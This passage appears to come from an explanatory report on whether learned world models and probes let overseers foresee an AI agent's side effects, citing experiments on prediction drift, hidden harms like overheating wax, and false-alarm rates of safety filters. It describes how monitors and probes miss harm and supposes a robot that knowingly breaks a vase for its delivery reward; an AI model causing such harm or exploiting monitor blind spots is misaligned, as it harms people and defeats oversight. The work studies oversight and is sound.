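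As in the earlier block task, the Dreamer policy's reward included a penalty for failures. The disagreement filter doesn't need a list of every possible harm, but it detects unfamiliarity rather than damage. The parcel robot breaks the vase on its everyday route. Its model predicts that route well, so disagreement would be low there and higher on the harmless detour.

Predictions can also be wrong when disagreement is low. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) unrolled Dreamer-type models for 50 steps in four tasks with simulated bodies and ran the same actions in the simulator. The error in the predicted body positions grew with each step. When the model started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its usual level. *Biased Dreams* reports that predictions tend to drift back towards familiar latent states, whatever the body does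 in the simulator. Body position, unlike the vase, affects reward in these tasks. If predictions about the vase drift in the same way, a model could begin to predict an unusual collision and then drift back to predicting an ordinary room with the vase intact.

Probes and decoders are also less reliable on unfamiliar states. In Guei and colleagues' study of MuZero, the decoder reconstructed bricks, ghosts and the ball much less accurately for states from early in training, which the final agent no longer visited. An overseer testing a vase probe on unrolled states should therefore include unusual plans.

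### Harm that the camera can't show

Some harms don't meet the first condition because they don't appear in the observation. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) distinguish harm that the model can't recognise even while it is happening from harm that it can recognise but not predict.

To study the first kind, they had a robot hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. A safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With a Dreamer world model trained on ordinary colour images, the filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of 20 trials. With a model trained on infrared images as well, the filter always lifted the pan. A linear probe on the colour images had an accuracy of 87% for overheating, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe frames, was only 63%. Guessing gives 50%.

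Training can make up for some of the missing information. Kim and colleagues trained another model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones too. The current temperature was no easier to read from its encoder's output, but the filter now lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk, even though it couldn't detect exactly when to lift it.

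For the second kind of harm, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake once.

A vase has similar hidden properties: two vases can look the same although one is glued to the table.

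### How many alarms would be real?

Side effects are usually rare, so even a good probe can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 plans and 1% of them, or 100, would break something. The probe detects 90% of the harmful plans and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It raises

$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 9{,}900 = 90 + 495 = 585$$

alarms. Only 90 of them, about 15%, are real, and the probe misses another ten harmful plans.

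For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the probe could flag no more than about 0.9% of harmless plans. A second check could also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones would pass both checks, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be real. But the number of missed harms would rise from 10 to 19, and two probes on the same world model will probably share many mistakes. Wang and colleagues make the related point in their survey that a model is useful for evaluating an agent only if it is independent enough of that agent.

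The wax experiment is a real example with a higher base rate, as about 10% of its test sequences ended in overheating. Using only colour images and predicting 16 steps ahead, Kim and colleagues' model caught 82% of these, but only 36% of its alarms were correct. Adding infrared images raised the share of correct alarms to 95% and left the detection rate about the same.

False alarms stop the robot from doing harmless things. In the rice task, Kim and colleagues set each model's alarm threshold to let through about 12% of spills. For the model with only a camera, this meant blocking any plan with more than a 2% predicted chance of a spill. That model blocked 82% of pours from an empty bottle, while the model with touch blocked 40%. Both let through 14% of pours from a full bottle.

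### Would a capable agent foresee the harm itself?

One argument that the latent state could support foresight of side effects is that capable agents need broad models. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned to predict its environment. A household robot that sometimes has to dust vases or put flowers in them needs to know what breaks them, and it can use the same model when it delivers parcels. Damage may also affect later reward, for instance if the owner switches off a robot that breaks things. A capable agent then has an instrumental reason to protect the vase.

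The opposing argument is that a narrow objective gives the agent no reason to use what it has modelled about side effects. A parcel robot can predict with certainty that the vase will break and still prefer the direct route. Greater capability improves its predictions but doesn't change that preference. A robot that learned about vases from another task may also never use that knowledge during delivery, since training rewards only the delivery.

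Nakamura and colleagues' block experiment partly supports the second argument. Dreamer often toppled blocks despite a penalty, but did so less often with a safety value learned inside the same world model. The world model therefore seems to have contained information that could prevent some of the damage, but the policy didn't use it well enough. With a penalty of zero, training would have done even less to make the policy use that information.

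The two arguments are compatible because one is about what an agent can predict and the other is about how it uses the prediction. The ability to predict may be enough for an overseer. If the robot has also learned to put flowers in the vase, the overseer could unroll the parcel plan and check the value of the flower task in the final predicted state. If the model and the value estimates are accurate there, a value that stays high on the detour but falls to zero on the direct route would reveal the damage without a separate probe. This would work only for damage that affects a task the agent has learned.

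Designers could also use such predictions in an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's reward when it disturbs its environment. But *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) warns developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested impact penalty.
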